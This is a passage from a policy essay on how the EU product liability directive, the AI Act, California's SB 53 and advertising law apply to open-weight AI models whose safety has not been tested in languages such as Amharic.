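Two uncertainties limit all this. The first is whether a wrong answer counts as a defect in the software or merely as bad information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The new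 directive likewise says that information is not a product.

A developer could argue that its model's medical advice resembles the horseradish tip. A patient could reply that the software produced the advice, so a model that turns "antibiotic" into "insecticide" has malfunctioned like a faulty glucose meter. The patient has the better argument when the product is a translation tool or a medical assistant, because such products are meant to give correct answers. It is harder to say what the public is entitled to expect from a general-purpose model.

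The other uncertainty is when free software is exempt. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish an Amharic model are unlikely to be liable under it. It does cover developers that charge for software or take users' personal data in exchange, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (its ability to work with other software). It is less clear whether it covers a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its cloud service. If that counts as non-commercial, a business that later builds the model into a product can be liable for the model's defects, while the developer is not.

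The directive also treats adapters very differently from how the AI Act does, because it sets no computing threshold. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. Where no other product-safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change qualifies if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk.

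The company in Rome could therefore fall below the AI Act's threshold for being the model's provider by a factor of 5,000 and still be its manufacturer in a claim for compensation. It has a defence if the fault lies in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect, but it would need evidence of this. That gives it a financial reason to compare the model's answers before and after training and to keep the records.

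### California's list of languages

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of the four that explicitly requires developers to list the languages a model supports. Developers must publish the list, with the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, before or when they release a new frontier model. The law covers open-weight releases because it applies when a developer makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy.

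The law covers very few open-weight developers. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, more than twice what the largest Llama 3.1 model used. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 doesn't define "supported" or ask for any safety results by language. A developer could list 140 languages because they were in its training data, or 12 because it had tested those, and readers couldn't tell which standard it had used. The law's main safety duties don't make up for this omission, because they concern catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. California could make the list more useful by asking developers to mark which languages they had tested for safety.

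### What a regulator could demand for untested Amharic

Suppose a company released an open-weight model in the EU in September 2026 and published detailed results showing that it is very safe in English. The model also writes fluent Amharic, but nobody has tested its safety in that language. What the Commission can demand in October 2026 depends on the model's licence and how powerful the model is.

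| The release | What the Commission can demand | What it would learn about Amharic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free and open-source licence, no systemic risk | The copyright policy and the public summary of training content | That Amharic was in the training data, if the summary names it |
| Restrictive licence, no systemic risk | The same, plus the technical documentation and the information for companies building on the model | The results of any Amharic tests, and arguably that there were none |
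| Any licence, with systemic risk | All of the above, plus evidence that the company has tested for systemic risks and reduced them | Whether Amharic requests get past safeguards against large-scale harms |

The Commission can also ask the company to show that its licence qualifies for the exemption. But in the first case it has no clear power to order an Amharic safety test or demand a warning. A developer with a restrictive licence must document more than one with a genuinely open licence, although both models pose the same danger to Amharic speakers.

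If the model were above California's threshold, the company would have had to list the languages the model supports, which would show whether Amharic was one of them. The attorney general could pursue a large company that left out the list. An Amharic speaker injured in October could not normally rely on the new liability directive, because the company released the model before December. A new version released in January could be covered.

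Older laws against misleading advertising may be more useful. If a company says its model is "safe in over 100 languages" but has tested it only in English, EU consumer authorities can act against the claim as misleading to consumers, and the US Federal Trade Commission can ask what evidence supports it. These laws can apply without mentioning AI or specific languages. They enforce the developer's easiest moral duty, not to overclaim, and a company can avoid them by making no claim about safety in other languages.

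Most Amharic speakers live in Ethiopia, where the EU's and California's regulators have no duty to protect them. Ethiopian authorities can't use the European Commission's powers to request documents. They can read whatever the developer publishes to comply with EU or California rules, and because the weights are open, they can test the model without permission. A health ministry choosing a model can also refuse to buy any service whose supplier won't show its Amharic safety results. The supplier would then have a commercial reason to ask the developer for the results or to pay for the test itself.
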